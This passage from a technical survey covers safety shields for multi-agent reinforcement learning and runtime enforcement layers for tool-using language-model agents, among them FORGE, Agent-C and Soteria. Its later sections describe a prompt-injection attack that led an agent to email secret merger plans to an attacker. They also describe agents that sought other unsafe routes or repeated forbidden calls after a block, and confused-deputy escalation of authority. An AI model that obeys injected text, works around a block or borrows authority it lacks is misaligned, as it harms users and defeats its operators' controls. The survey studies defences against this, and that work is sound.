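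The program computes these shields while the agents act, and each shield covers only the next *k* steps. On grid maps with four agents, dynamic shields prevented all collisions, and agents needed fewer steps than with factored shields. Xiao and colleagues also tested continuous tasks in which agents have momentum and can brake. With 12 agents heading for separate landmarks, agents trained only with a collision penalty averaged 38 collisions in testing, while agents with dynamic shields had none and earned more reward (−129 against −141). Control barrier functions also prevented every collision. Agents using them earned slightly more reward than those with dynamic shields in groups of four, but less in groups of eight or twelve.

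Xiao and colleagues give a proof that every step is safe. Brorholt and colleagues object, rightly it seems, that a *k*-step lookahead does not guarantee safety indefinitely. The proof shows that agents visit no unsafe state while a given shield is in force, but it assumes that the next shield can start from wherever the last one ended. With a lookahead of one step, the car approaching a wall could speed up into a state where a crash is unavoidable, leaving the next shield no safe action to allow. A lookahead of three steps would be enough for this car, since it can always stop within three steps. The same problem can arise when groups merge. For example, two fast vehicles approaching head-on must come under a common shield while they still have room to brake.

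Another weakness is that if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a central one, which requires the amount of computation the method was meant to avoid. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how long the computation can take.

In a final experiment, they removed the brake and had the program learn the agents' dynamics from experience. The safety rate with eight agents was then above 90% rather than perfect. This rate appears to be the share of steps without a collision, so there could still be a collision in nearly one step out of ten.

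### Splitting a central shield into local ones

All the shields described so far exchange information while the agents act. When agents cannot communicate, each needs its own shield, which uses that agent's observations to list its permitted actions. Such lists forbid some safe joint actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows why with a small example.

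Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The team gets the highest reward from (1,0). A central shield can permit all three safe joint actions because it observes both choices. A local shield observes only its own agent's choice, so without an assumption about the other agent it has to forbid 1, because the other agent might also play 1. If agent 2 is guaranteed always to play 0, agent 1's shield can permit both actions.

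| Basis for the shields | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Joint actions that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central shield sees both choices | 0 or 1, depending on agent 2 | 0 or 1, depending on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Local shields assume nothing | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 2 promises to play 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 1 promises to play 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

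The promise restores the best joint action without allowing the unsafe one. But independent lists cannot permit both (1,0) and (0,1) without also permitting (1,1), because both lists would contain 1. Independent lists permit every combination of their entries, so the permitted joint actions form a Cartesian product, *R¹* × *R²*, where *Rⁱ* is agent *i*'s list.

Dividing the purchasing agents' €10,000 into two budgets of €5,000 is a decomposition of this kind. The agents no longer need to check a shared balance, but they also can't place orders of €6,000 and €3,000, even though the total is under €10,000.

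Melcer, Amato and Tripakis's *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives such lists from a central shield. As Adalat and colleagues describe the method, for each state of the central shield and what the agents observe, a program starts from one joint action known to be safe. It then adds actions to the agents' lists one at a time, keeping an addition only if every resulting combination is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state. The agents don't need to communicate at run time, and the method preserves the central shield's safety guarantee.

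If the program starts from (0,0) in the two-agent example, it should do better than shields that assume nothing. It can add 1 to agent 1's list, but it must then refuse 1 for agent 2. If it begins with agent 2 instead, it ends up with (0,0) and (0,1), and the team loses its best joint action. The procedure does not account for which joint action earns more.

How much decentralising a shield affects performance depends on the task. Melcer and colleagues found that agents with decentralised shields performed comparably to agents with central ones in several tasks. In grid-world experiments that included a task with momentum, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield. The method removes the need for agents to communicate, but it still requires computing the central shield first, and that computation grows exponentially.

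Earlier multi-agent shields also required all agents to observe the same information, as Melcer, Amato and Tripakis note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). Most real tasks do not meet this condition, and that paper extends decomposition to agents with different observations. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers, describes how to learn shields for cooperative agents without a supplied model or specification, although all the agents must still observe the full state.

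### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute each local shield directly in the few variables that its agent observes, without a central shield. Each local shield relies on guarantees from certain other agents. Their main example is a platoon of cars in a single lane, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car, and a learned policy drives each of the others. Car *i* observes its own speed, the speed of car *i* + 1 ahead and the distance *dᵢ* between them. Once a second it brakes, coasts or accelerates. Every distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

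Even if each car is responsible only for the distance in front of it, no shield can guarantee that distance for any car except the last. Any other car might be hit from behind, and in the model a collision brings both cars to a standstill. A car that cannot move cannot control its distance to the car ahead. Letting it observe the car behind would not help, because it could see the crash coming but not prevent it.

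A car with another behind it needs a guarantee that the other will not hit it. Car 1 is at the back, so its shield needs no assumption. Car 2's shield assumes that car 1 keeps its distance, car 3's shield relies on cars 1 and 2, and so on up the platoon. If *φᵢ* is the property that car *i* guarantees, a program computes the shield for *φᵢ* in a model that excludes behaviour violating *φ*₁, …, *φᵢ*₋₁. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shields together enforce every *φᵢ*, provided that they allow at least one joint action in every state. The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, in which two cars are each judged safe because the other is.

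Local shields take far less time to compute than a central one. With three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. They then reduced the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50, which made the problem much smaller. The central shield then took 78 minutes to compute, and the local ones took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and because the cars are alike, it could serve all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

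The same order, or its reverse, can also help with learning. Since no shielded car hits the one ahead, a car's policy only has to deal with the traffic in front of it. Training can start with the front car and work backwards, so that each policy learns among cars that already drive as they will after deployment. This avoids much of the difficulty of learning while other agents' policies keep changing. The score was the sum of the following distances over 100 seconds, so lower is better. Shielded cars trained this way scored 26,435, against 71,871 for shielded cars that chose at random among their permitted actions. The best unshielded policy, trained with a standard multi-agent method called MAPPO, scored 16,854, but it followed very closely and risked a crash. Many other MAPPO policies scored above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe distances.

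A second example, a chemical plant with ten storage units, shows that these guarantees can restrict agents more than safety requires. The specification forbids any unit to overflow, but it requires only units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, never to run empty. Unit 9 can't guarantee this alone, because its one outside supplier may not cover the demand. The designers therefore required every unit to guarantee that it won't run empty. This makes the plant safe, but it also prevents the other eight units from using up their stock, even when this would do no harm. Computing the shields took less than a second. Policies trained in order reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded policies.

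Someone has to find suitable promises, and Brorholt and colleagues call this an art. In both examples the promises followed fairly directly from the specification. The method also requires ordering the agents so that none relies on a later one, and many teams can't be ordered this way.

### Promises that depend on one another

Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on one another in a circle. In one of their test environments, two holders stand on pressure plates to keep two doors open while a runner passes through to the goal. Until it arrives, the runner must always have a way back. Without a promise from the holders, a local shield has to keep the runner out of both doorways. If the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it through.

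A contract contains one such obligation for each agent, written in temporal logic. It must pass two checks before use. The obligations together have to imply the overall specification, and the agents have to be able to fulfil them from the starting state. For the second check, a program builds a product whose states *x* combine the state of the environment with a record of each agent's obligation. Starting with *W*₀ as the set of all these states, it computes

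*W*ₖ₊₁ = { *x* : no obligation is broken in *x*, and there are non-empty lists *R¹*, …, *Rⁿ* such that every joint action in *R¹* × … × *Rⁿ* leads only to states in *W*ₖ }.

The program repeats this until nothing changes, as it does for a single agent. If the starting state remains, the program certifies the contract, and each agent receives its own list of actions for every remaining state. A list may contain just one action, and if every agent's list for a state does, the contract prescribes the whole joint action there.

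Circular promises are often unreliable because "I will keep mine if you keep yours" is consistent with both agents breaking theirs. The certification avoids this problem by working forward in time. The agents start in a state where no obligation is broken, and every combination of permitted actions leads to another such state. No agent's safety at one step depends on what another agent will do later, because the program has already checked all the combinations for the current step.

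The agents do not communicate while they act, so each must be able to work out its current list from the contract and its own observations. This condition is hard to meet in a partially observed environment, because the list may depend on something that only another agent can see.

Because several contracts may be safe, the program certifies a library of them before training and then learns which one to use. It runs one contract for a few episodes, records the team's reward, then picks the next, favoring contracts that have recently earned high rewards or that it has tried less often. In the two-agent example, it could learn that the team earns more when agent 2 makes the promise. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available if some contract in the library permits it, but not that the learning process will find that contract.

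The evaluation covered six environments, including railway routing, warehouse robots and a small platoon, and 15 algorithmic variants, each run three times. In three environments, local shields that make no assumptions either did not exist or, as with the pressure plates, kept the runner away from the doors. In the others, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with such shields and came close to the result of a team with central control and a central shield. Training took about as long with contracts as with ordinary local shields, not counting the time to build the library.

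That search can be long. For the platoon, the program considered 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 22. For a foraging task, it certified 390 of 4,097. In each environment, at most two of the certified contracts imposed obligations stricter than the overall specification, so the experiments provide little evidence about choosing among many different ways of cooperating.

The results also provide little evidence about large teams. The standard set-ups had two or three controlled agents, and the product contains the full state of the environment, so certifying a contract should become exponentially harder as agents are added. Brorholt and colleagues used ordered promises to make a platoon of ten cars feasible. The circular contracts allow cooperation that an order would exclude, but the results give no evidence that they scale as well.

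### When only some agents have shields

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a softer kind of shield that makes unsafe actions less likely without necessarily blocking them. Each agent's shield is a small logic program that estimates *P*(safe | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* is safe in state *s*. It then changes the agent's policy *π* to

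*π*⁺(*a* | *s*) = *P*(safe | *s*, *a*) · *π*(*a* | *s*) / *P*_π(safe | *s*),

where the denominator is the probability that the original policy acts safely. Suppose an agent chooses equally between two actions that are safe with probability 0.9 and 0.3. The shield changes the choice to 75% and 25%, and the overall probability of a safe action rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

The computation grows only linearly with the number of agents, because each one has a separate shield. The guarantee is correspondingly weak, since the shielded policies are at least as safe in expectation as the original ones, but any particular step may still be unsafe. A shield rules out an action completely only when the logic program assigns it zero probability of being safe. "Safe" can also mean complying with a social norm, and in most of these experiments it means cooperating.

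In one game, two hunters earn 5 each if both hunt a stag, and a hunter who chooses a hare earns 2 whatever the other does. Hunting a stag alone brings a penalty. Unshielded agents settled on hares, while agents whose shields forbade hares earned 5 each. In a grid version of the game, a strong shield raised the reward per episode from about 14 to 387. But penalties for hunting alone rose from 5.5 to 11.1, because the shield encouraged agents to go after stags before a partner was there. An agent can thus comply with its shield and still run into a harm that the shield's rules do not cover.

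Chatterji and Acar studied partial shielding by varying how many of the five agents in a public goods game had shields, from none to all. Each agent either keeps a coin or pays it into a common pot, and the game multiplies the pot by a factor and divides it equally among the agents. With a factor of 3, each coin paid in returns 3 to the group but only 0.6 to the payer, so a selfish agent keeps its coin. The shields made agents pay in. As more agents had shields, the group cooperated more, and it also earned more where cooperation benefits the group.

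The effect was stronger when all the agents shared one neural network. Training a shielded agent then also changed the policies of the unshielded ones, and they cooperated more even where this reduced their own reward. In the grid version of the stag hunt, shielding two of the five agents was enough for a clear improvement with a fully shared network. Without any shields, however, the fully shared network performed worst.

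This is evidence that shielding some agents can influence how others learn, but the influence passes through the network the agents share, so it would not reach an agent that a different company trained. The unshielded agents violate the norm less often, but they can still violate it.

### When an agent joins from outside or a shield fails

Every proof in this section assumes that each agent obeys its shield and that there are no agents other than those listed, except any that the abstraction treats as part of the environment. If either assumption fails, how much of the proof still holds depends on the kind of shield.

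If a central shield fails, every agent loses protection at once. A new agent also invalidates the shield's proof, unless the abstraction already includes an uncontrolled agent that may behave as the newcomer does. Without one, someone has to compute a new shield for *n* + 1 agents. A factored shield can admit a newcomer that requests entry to a block with room for it. If the newcomer enters without a request, that block loses its proof, but the other blocks keep theirs until the newcomer crosses into them. A dynamic shield can include a newcomer the next time the program computes the shield, provided it detects the newcomer early enough. If the shield cannot correct the newcomer's actions, it has to allow for every action the newcomer could take.

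Local shields fail less visibly. Suppose agent 2 has promised to play 0, and agent 1 relies on this and plays 1. If agent 2's shield fails and agent 2 plays 1, the result is (1,1), which is unsafe, even though agent 1's shield worked as designed. A shield that did not rely on agent 2's promise would have kept agent 1 at 0, and the same failure would have led to (0,1), which is safe. Some of the restrictions that cautious shields impose therefore protect against the failure of another shield, and a contract that lifts them removes this protection.

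In the platoon, a shield failure invalidates guarantees in the order in which they depend on one another. If car 3's shield fails, car 3 may hit car 4. Car 4 can then no longer guarantee its distance to car 5, and the proofs for all the controlled cars further ahead fail in turn. Cars 1 and 2 keep their guarantees, which rely only on cars behind, provided that their shields' model includes how abruptly a crashed car can stop. A car from outside the platoon that pulls in between cars 3 and 4 does more harm. It gives car 4 no guarantee, and it shortens the gap in front of car 3 in a way the model does not include, so car 3 may end up outside its winning region.

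With circular contracts, one broken obligation invalidates the proof for the whole team. The proof can also fail if agents hold different contracts, even when they all obey their shields. For example, if agent 1's contract requires agent 2 to play 0, and agent 2's contract requires agent 1 to play 0, they may both play 1. Adalat and colleagues therefore require the agents to agree on the active contract, and their proof covers contract changes only when an episode ends and the environment resets. A system that runs continuously never resets, so changing its contract safely would need a further proof.

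One precaution is to switch to shields that make no assumptions as soon as someone detects a failure. In the two-agent example, this works if someone detects the failure before the next joint action. In the platoon, no such shield exists for any car with another car behind it. If a holder steps off its plate after the runner has gone through the door, it is too late to tell the runner to stay out of the doorway.

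## Runtime enforcement for language-model agents that use tools

Every shield described so far depends on an abstraction that lists what can follow each action. Nobody can write one for an agent that answers customers, edits files and sends emails. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs and may include free text. An enforcement layer for these agents therefore checks its rules against the proposed call and the recorded history of what the agents have read, written and done, because it can observe both.

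If *h* is the history and *c* the proposed call, the layer allows *c* when *h* followed by *c* still satisfies the specification. This check doesn't compute a winning region, so it can't guarantee that the agent can still finish its task within the rules. A customer-service agent can stop more safely than a car at speed because waiting usually does no harm, although the customer may go without a refund they are owed.

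### One call from proposal to feedback

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer called FORGE that treats every agent as an untrusted program that may attempt anything. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside supplier and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction from an attacker to send internal data to an outside address. This attack, called a prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

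FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as events:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| *v*₀ | A system message configures the agent |
| *v*₁ | The user asks for the summary |
| *v*₂ | The agent calls the file reader on the supplier's document |
| *v*₃ | The file system returns the document (untrusted) |
| *v*₄ | The agent calls the file reader on an internal file |
| *v*₅ | The file system returns the file (secret) |
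| *v*₆ | The agent tries to email an outside address |

The happens-before relation links an event to later events that it may have influenced. Each agent's events are linked in the order they occur. A message happens before anything its recipient does after receiving it. A tool call happens before its result, and the result happens before anything that uses it. These links combine into chains. Two events with no chain between them count as concurrent, even if one has an earlier clock time.

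The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. Five rules cover the example:

- *Tainted*(*e*) if *UntrustedInput*(*e*)
- *Tainted*(*e*) if *DependsOn*(*e*, *e′*) and *Tainted*(*e′*)
- *HasSecret*(*e*) if *SensitiveInput*(*e*)
- *HasSecret*(*e*) if *DependsOn*(*e*, *e′*) and *HasSecret*(*e′*)
- *Deny*(*a*) if *ExternalSend*(*a*) and *Tainted*(*a*) and *HasSecret*(*a*)

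Two of these rules are recursive, so they follow dependencies through any number of steps. The email *v*₆ is tainted because it depends on the untrusted document *v*₃. It also depends on the secret file *v*₅. The last rule denies any external send that depends on both untrusted and secret data, so it blocks this email. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, the email could go out. These rules would also allow an email that contains secrets but was not influenced by untrusted text, so a company that wants to block such emails needs another rule.

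When the agent proposes the email, FORGE handles the call as follows.

1. A wrapper around the function that runs tools suspends the call before it has any effect.
2. FORGE finds the message that led to the call and waits until its record includes everything that message depends on.
3. It collects facts about the call, such as the tool and the recipient, and about the history. It also verifies the caller's credentials, so an agent cannot simply claim to be someone else.
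4. A Datalog engine derives everything that follows from these facts. The evaluation always ends and has only one possible result.
5. If the engine derives a denial, FORGE blocks the call, even if another rule permits it. If it derives only a permission, the call goes ahead. If it derives neither, the operator's default applies.
6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually a suggestion. Here the feedback explains that the email would send out sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and advises against emailing external addresses.

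Denial overrides permission, so nobody can accidentally cancel a prohibition by adding a new permission. The check is also fast. With 32 agents running at once on a customer-service workload, the median verdict took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side.

A rule can also block a call because something is missing, such as an approval. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so FORGE blocks a compliant call if it fails to record an approval, and allows a violating call if it fails to record that a document was untrusted. Its guarantee therefore holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are correct.

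Palumbo and colleagues tested the email attack five times on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini. The injected text claimed to come from a mandatory compliance audit. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker all five times. With FORGE, the agent never sent them, and it still completed a harmless email task every time. Five runs of one attack is a small sample, but the agent kept trying to send the forbidden email and FORGE kept blocking it.

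Rules about procedure also depend on the order of events. In a demonstration with a coding assistant, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until a security scan had covered every edit. A scan covered an edit only if the edit was in the scan's history, so the agent could not satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. The agent wrote a search function with a security hole and tried to publish it. When FORGE blocked it, the agent ran the scan, which found the hole, and then repaired the code and published it.

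### Dependencies that cross agents

Suppose three agents share the email task. One summarises the supplier's document, another reads the secret file, and both send messages to a third, which writes the email without opening either document. If the enforcement layer checks each agent only against its own history, it finds nothing wrong with any of the calls. FORGE carries the labels along with the messages, so both still reach the email.

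Merging all the agents' records into one log sorted by time would cause the opposite error. If a fourth agent emailed a customer just after the others had read the two files, the email would appear to depend on both files, although nothing from either had reached that agent. The happens-before relation leaves out this false connection.

Even so, FORGE records only what may have influenced an event. It treats a model's output as depending on every message in the model's context, because it is hard to tell which ones the model used. An agent that has read one web page and one confidential file may therefore be unable to email outside recipients for the rest of the conversation. FORGE can wrongly block an action if it records a surplus dependency, and it can miss a violation if a dependency is missing from its record.

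### Authority that shrinks as it passes on

The same record shows on whose behalf an agent is acting. When an agent delegates a task, the recipient should get no more authority than the first agent can give. If *P*₀ is the set of actions open to the user and *P*₁, …, *Pₙ* are the sets open to the agents along the chain, the last agent should be limited to

*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Pₙ*.

Without this limit, an agent with few rights can get a forbidden action done by asking an agent with more rights to do it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

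Suppose a coordinating agent may spend €6,000 with approved suppliers, and a purchasing agent can technically pay anyone any amount. While the purchasing agent works for the coordinator, it should be bound by the same limits. If the coordinator delegates to two purchasing agents, it must also divide the budget between them. An agent's permissions should expand only when someone with the wider authority, such as a manager, approves it.

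An approval should also end with the task it was given for. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with a system of five agents that investigates drug side effects. An agent could query the US drug regulator's label database only for a user with the right role, and only after a supervisor had approved that particular instance of the agent. In 15 runs without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were correct both with and without it. The average run took 67 seconds with FORGE instead of 59, because agents were refused and had to register and try again. The test measured whether agents followed the approval procedure, and gives little evidence about whether the supervisor approved the right requests.

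Approving queries between pairs of agents is a weaker safeguard than limiting the whole chain of queries. In another demonstration, four agents separately handle one person's private life and dealings with their manager, project team and clients. The client agent may query the project agent, which may query the private one, so a client's question could reach the private agent through two permitted steps. A separate rule holds back the project agent's answers to clients until a vice-president has approved sharing. Under a further rule, a language model checks whether a reply gives private reasons for someone's absence, and this check can err like any other model judgement.

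### What the rule languages can express

FORGE is strongest where influence passes through many events. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, suits conditions on individual calls. Each rule combines a trigger, such as a call to the refund tool, with predicates that the monitor tests when the trigger occurs. Palumbo and colleagues, a rival team, say AgentSpec also supports constraints over the history, but not recursive rules or tracking dependencies across agents.

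*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules mainly constrain the order of tool calls. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires one call followed by another. *Forall* constrains every call of a kind, and *Exists* requires at least one. A rule can also query the tools' database without changing it. For example, a rule can require that before an agent opens an order, it has identified the customer and the database shows that the order belongs to that customer. The call history alone is not always enough to check who owns the order.

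Agent-C intervenes while the model is generating a tool call. Once the model has produced the tool's name and arguments, a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) tests the call against the history and the rules. If the call fails this test, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can restart generation from a chosen point in the text. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. If the model finds no compliant call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error.

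An enforcement layer cannot satisfy an *After* rule by blocking actions, because the rule requires the agent to act later. If every file the agent opens must later be closed, the layer can stop the agent from opening a file but cannot make it close one. Agent-C checks for unmet obligations when the agent tries to finish and ends the run with an error if any remain, but by then it may be too late to meet them.

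Soteria brings back some of the foresight that a shield gets from its abstraction. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the model write a plan with branches before it calls any tool. A verifier then checks that

- each call meets the conditions its tool requires;
- the plan cannot get stuck;
- every path through the plan satisfies the specification, including obligations that come due later.

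In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight checks how long ago the customer booked but not whether they have already flown part of the journey. The verifier rejects this plan and reports the missing check, and the model tries again. If no plan passes within eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. In either case, a monitor checks every tool call at run time, since the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent which steps remain.

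Soteria's rules can also track where a value came from. One rule requires a refund amount to derive from the reservation the agent looked up. A rule that checked only for an earlier lookup would let the agent look up a reservation and then invent the amount.

The plans are easier to verify when they are built from ready-made procedures for standard requests. With these procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The proofs assume that tools behave as described, and they do not cover plans with loops.

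| System | What a rule can refer to | When it checks | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A trigger and conditions on the call | Before each call | It blocks the call |
| Agent-C | Order of calls, their arguments and results, database state | While the model generates the call | The model generates another call |
| Soteria | Order of calls, arguments, results, origin of values | Before the task and before each call | The plan shows what to do next |
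| FORGE | Chains of influence across agents, identity, approvals | Before each call | The agent receives the reason |

Agent-C and Soteria both reached 100% compliance in their own tests, as any correct monitor should when judged by the rules it enforces. In tests on open-weight models by Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec raised average compliance from 38% to 82%. Part of the remaining 18% may be due to rules that AgentSpec's format could not express or that the researchers translated into it imperfectly.

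### Does blocking help the agent finish its task?

What matters to an operator is how many tasks the agent completes within the rules. The results so far seem to contradict one another.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, one of which had a pessimistic result. That study tested an enforcement layer on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The review calls this the verifier tax and stresses that nobody has yet replicated the result.

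Misses add up over many actions, as a shield's risk per step does. A layer that stops each unsafe action with probability 0.94 has about a 54% chance of stopping all ten of ten independent attempts. The result of under 5% can be attributed to blocking only to the extent that the same agents would have done better without it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking raised success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Success on the benchmark depends on whether the final database matches the correct one. Many of the airline tools are permissive. The cancellation tool, for instance, will cancel any existing reservation, whether or not the airline's rules allow it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

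The researchers added four gates, small programs that read the database and reject a call if it breaks a rule. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose by 19.2 percentage points. In the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting these by the number of tasks gives the total:

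(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 12.4 points.

Reddy and colleagues compared each block with what the agent should have done and found that the gates varied widely in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, and removing the baggage gate from a larger suite of five raised the success rate. The suite also let a call through if a gate crashed, and the researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the explanation that accompanied each block.

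A rough formula helps to reconcile the two results. Suppose blocks stop a ruinous action in a share *v* of tasks, and the agent then recovers with probability *r*. False blocks affect a share *f* of tasks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent then fails with probability *l*. Ignoring overlaps, the success rate changes by about

*vr* − *fl*.

In the airline tasks, an improper cancellation had usually ruined the result anyway, so blocking it did no harm and gave the agent another chance. When a customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation in one task, agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs across several configurations, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. In the study behind the verifier tax, *r* must have been small, since agents responded to a block by trying another violation. Agents with the gates occasionally did this too. In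 all five runs of one task, the agent repeated its forbidden call until it failed.

*v* is close to zero where tools check the rules themselves. The retail tools in τ²-bench return an error for many forbidden calls, and adding gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight retail tasks, within the margin of error. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected attempts. FORGE shows a similar contrast, raising average success across three stronger models from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks.

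FORGE was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that tools return. When the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, adding FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks, with no attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The rules blocked legitimate actions because they have to treat anything an outsider may have written as suspect. Under a stricter set of rules, which blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks.

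He et al. report the largest benefit, with 1.7 times the average success rate of the best competing methods and no violations, over 207 tasks with four models. The tasks came from the two τ²-bench domains and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks. Success means completing the task without breaking any of Soteria's formal rules, so a competing method that gets the right result but breaks a rule counts as failing. This standard is sensible for an operator who cares about all the rules, but some of them, such as reading a file back after writing it, matter less than others.

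If every completed task counts, with or without violations, the ratio of the same averages falls from 1.7 to about 1.2. By that measure, Soteria matched or beat the best competitor in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without enforcement and 18.6% with Soteria, but more than half of the completions without enforcement involved violations, which Soteria prevented.

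Much of Soteria's advantage also seems to come from its plans rather than from blocking. On the retail tasks, Opus's completion rate rose from 53.5% to 90.4%, although the tools there already enforce many rules. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. The unguarded baseline was also weak compared with FORGE's tests, where the older Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% of the retail tasks with no enforcement. The set-ups differ, and He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, so some of the gain may come from correcting unnecessary caution.

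A smaller repeat was less favourable to Soteria. Over five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, using three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

| Test | What counts as success | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four gates, airline, GPT-4o-mini | Correct result | 29.6% | 42.0% |
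| Gates, eight retail tasks | Correct result | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| FORGE, airline, three models | Correct result | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo without attacks | User's task completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct and compliant | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Soteria, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | Correct and compliant | 52.0% | 88.0% |

Blocking therefore helps most when tools accept forbidden calls, a violation would spoil the result anyway, and the agent can recover. Its drawbacks are greatest when the rules must treat ordinary material as a possible attack. Operators can't get a figure for a new system from any of these tests, but all of the tests suggest measuring false blocks and recoveries separately before deployment.

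### From written rules to formal ones

Someone has to turn an organisation's written rules into a form that a program can check. Language models can draft this version quickly, but the draft may differ in meaning from the original. On one benchmark reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, only between 24.8% and 34.2% of a model's translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Much of the output is valid code, so a wrong translation can look correct. Describing a whole planning problem may be harder than writing a single rule, and the review rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very uncertain, so this result is a reason for caution rather than an error rate for other languages.

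A published example from Agent-C shows how slightly a formal rule can differ from the written one. The written rule allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version allows the original payment method or any identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this, the formal rule permits refunds that the written one forbids, even though Kamath and colleagues present it as a faithful translation.

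FORGE's airline rules have a similar gap. They require the customer's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but the confirmation can come from anywhere in the conversation, even if it isn't about that reservation. A customer who agrees to change one flight could therefore satisfy the rule for another.

Palumbo and colleagues check that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the written text. The gift-card rule would pass the first check, and a hurried reviewer might well pass it on the second. Soteria's specifications also began as a model's translations, which people then checked clause by clause. The checking took a few hours for each benchmark, yet He and colleagues still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited their results. A monitor can report full compliance with a wrong rule, so the absence of violations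 is not evidence that the translation was right.

Concrete test cases can reveal faults that comparing texts would miss. For the refund rule, a tester could propose a refund to a gift card that does not exist, and to one that belongs to another customer. Compliant calls need testing as well. The baggage gate's makers found its faults only because they compared every block with a correct run.

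## What an enforcement layer can and cannot guarantee

Even when the formal rules match the written ones, some are impossible for any monitor to enforce. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits long before language-model agents existed.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements that can only be violated at a definite moment. In one of his examples, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing,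 and there is no moment at which doing nothing becomes a violation.

A monitor also cannot enforce rules against leaks exactly, but for a different reason. An email leaks a secret if the email would have been different had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only the email the agent actually wrote. It can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, as FORGE does when it blocks every outside email that depends on both untrusted and secret data. Such a rule always blocks some emails that would have revealed nothing.

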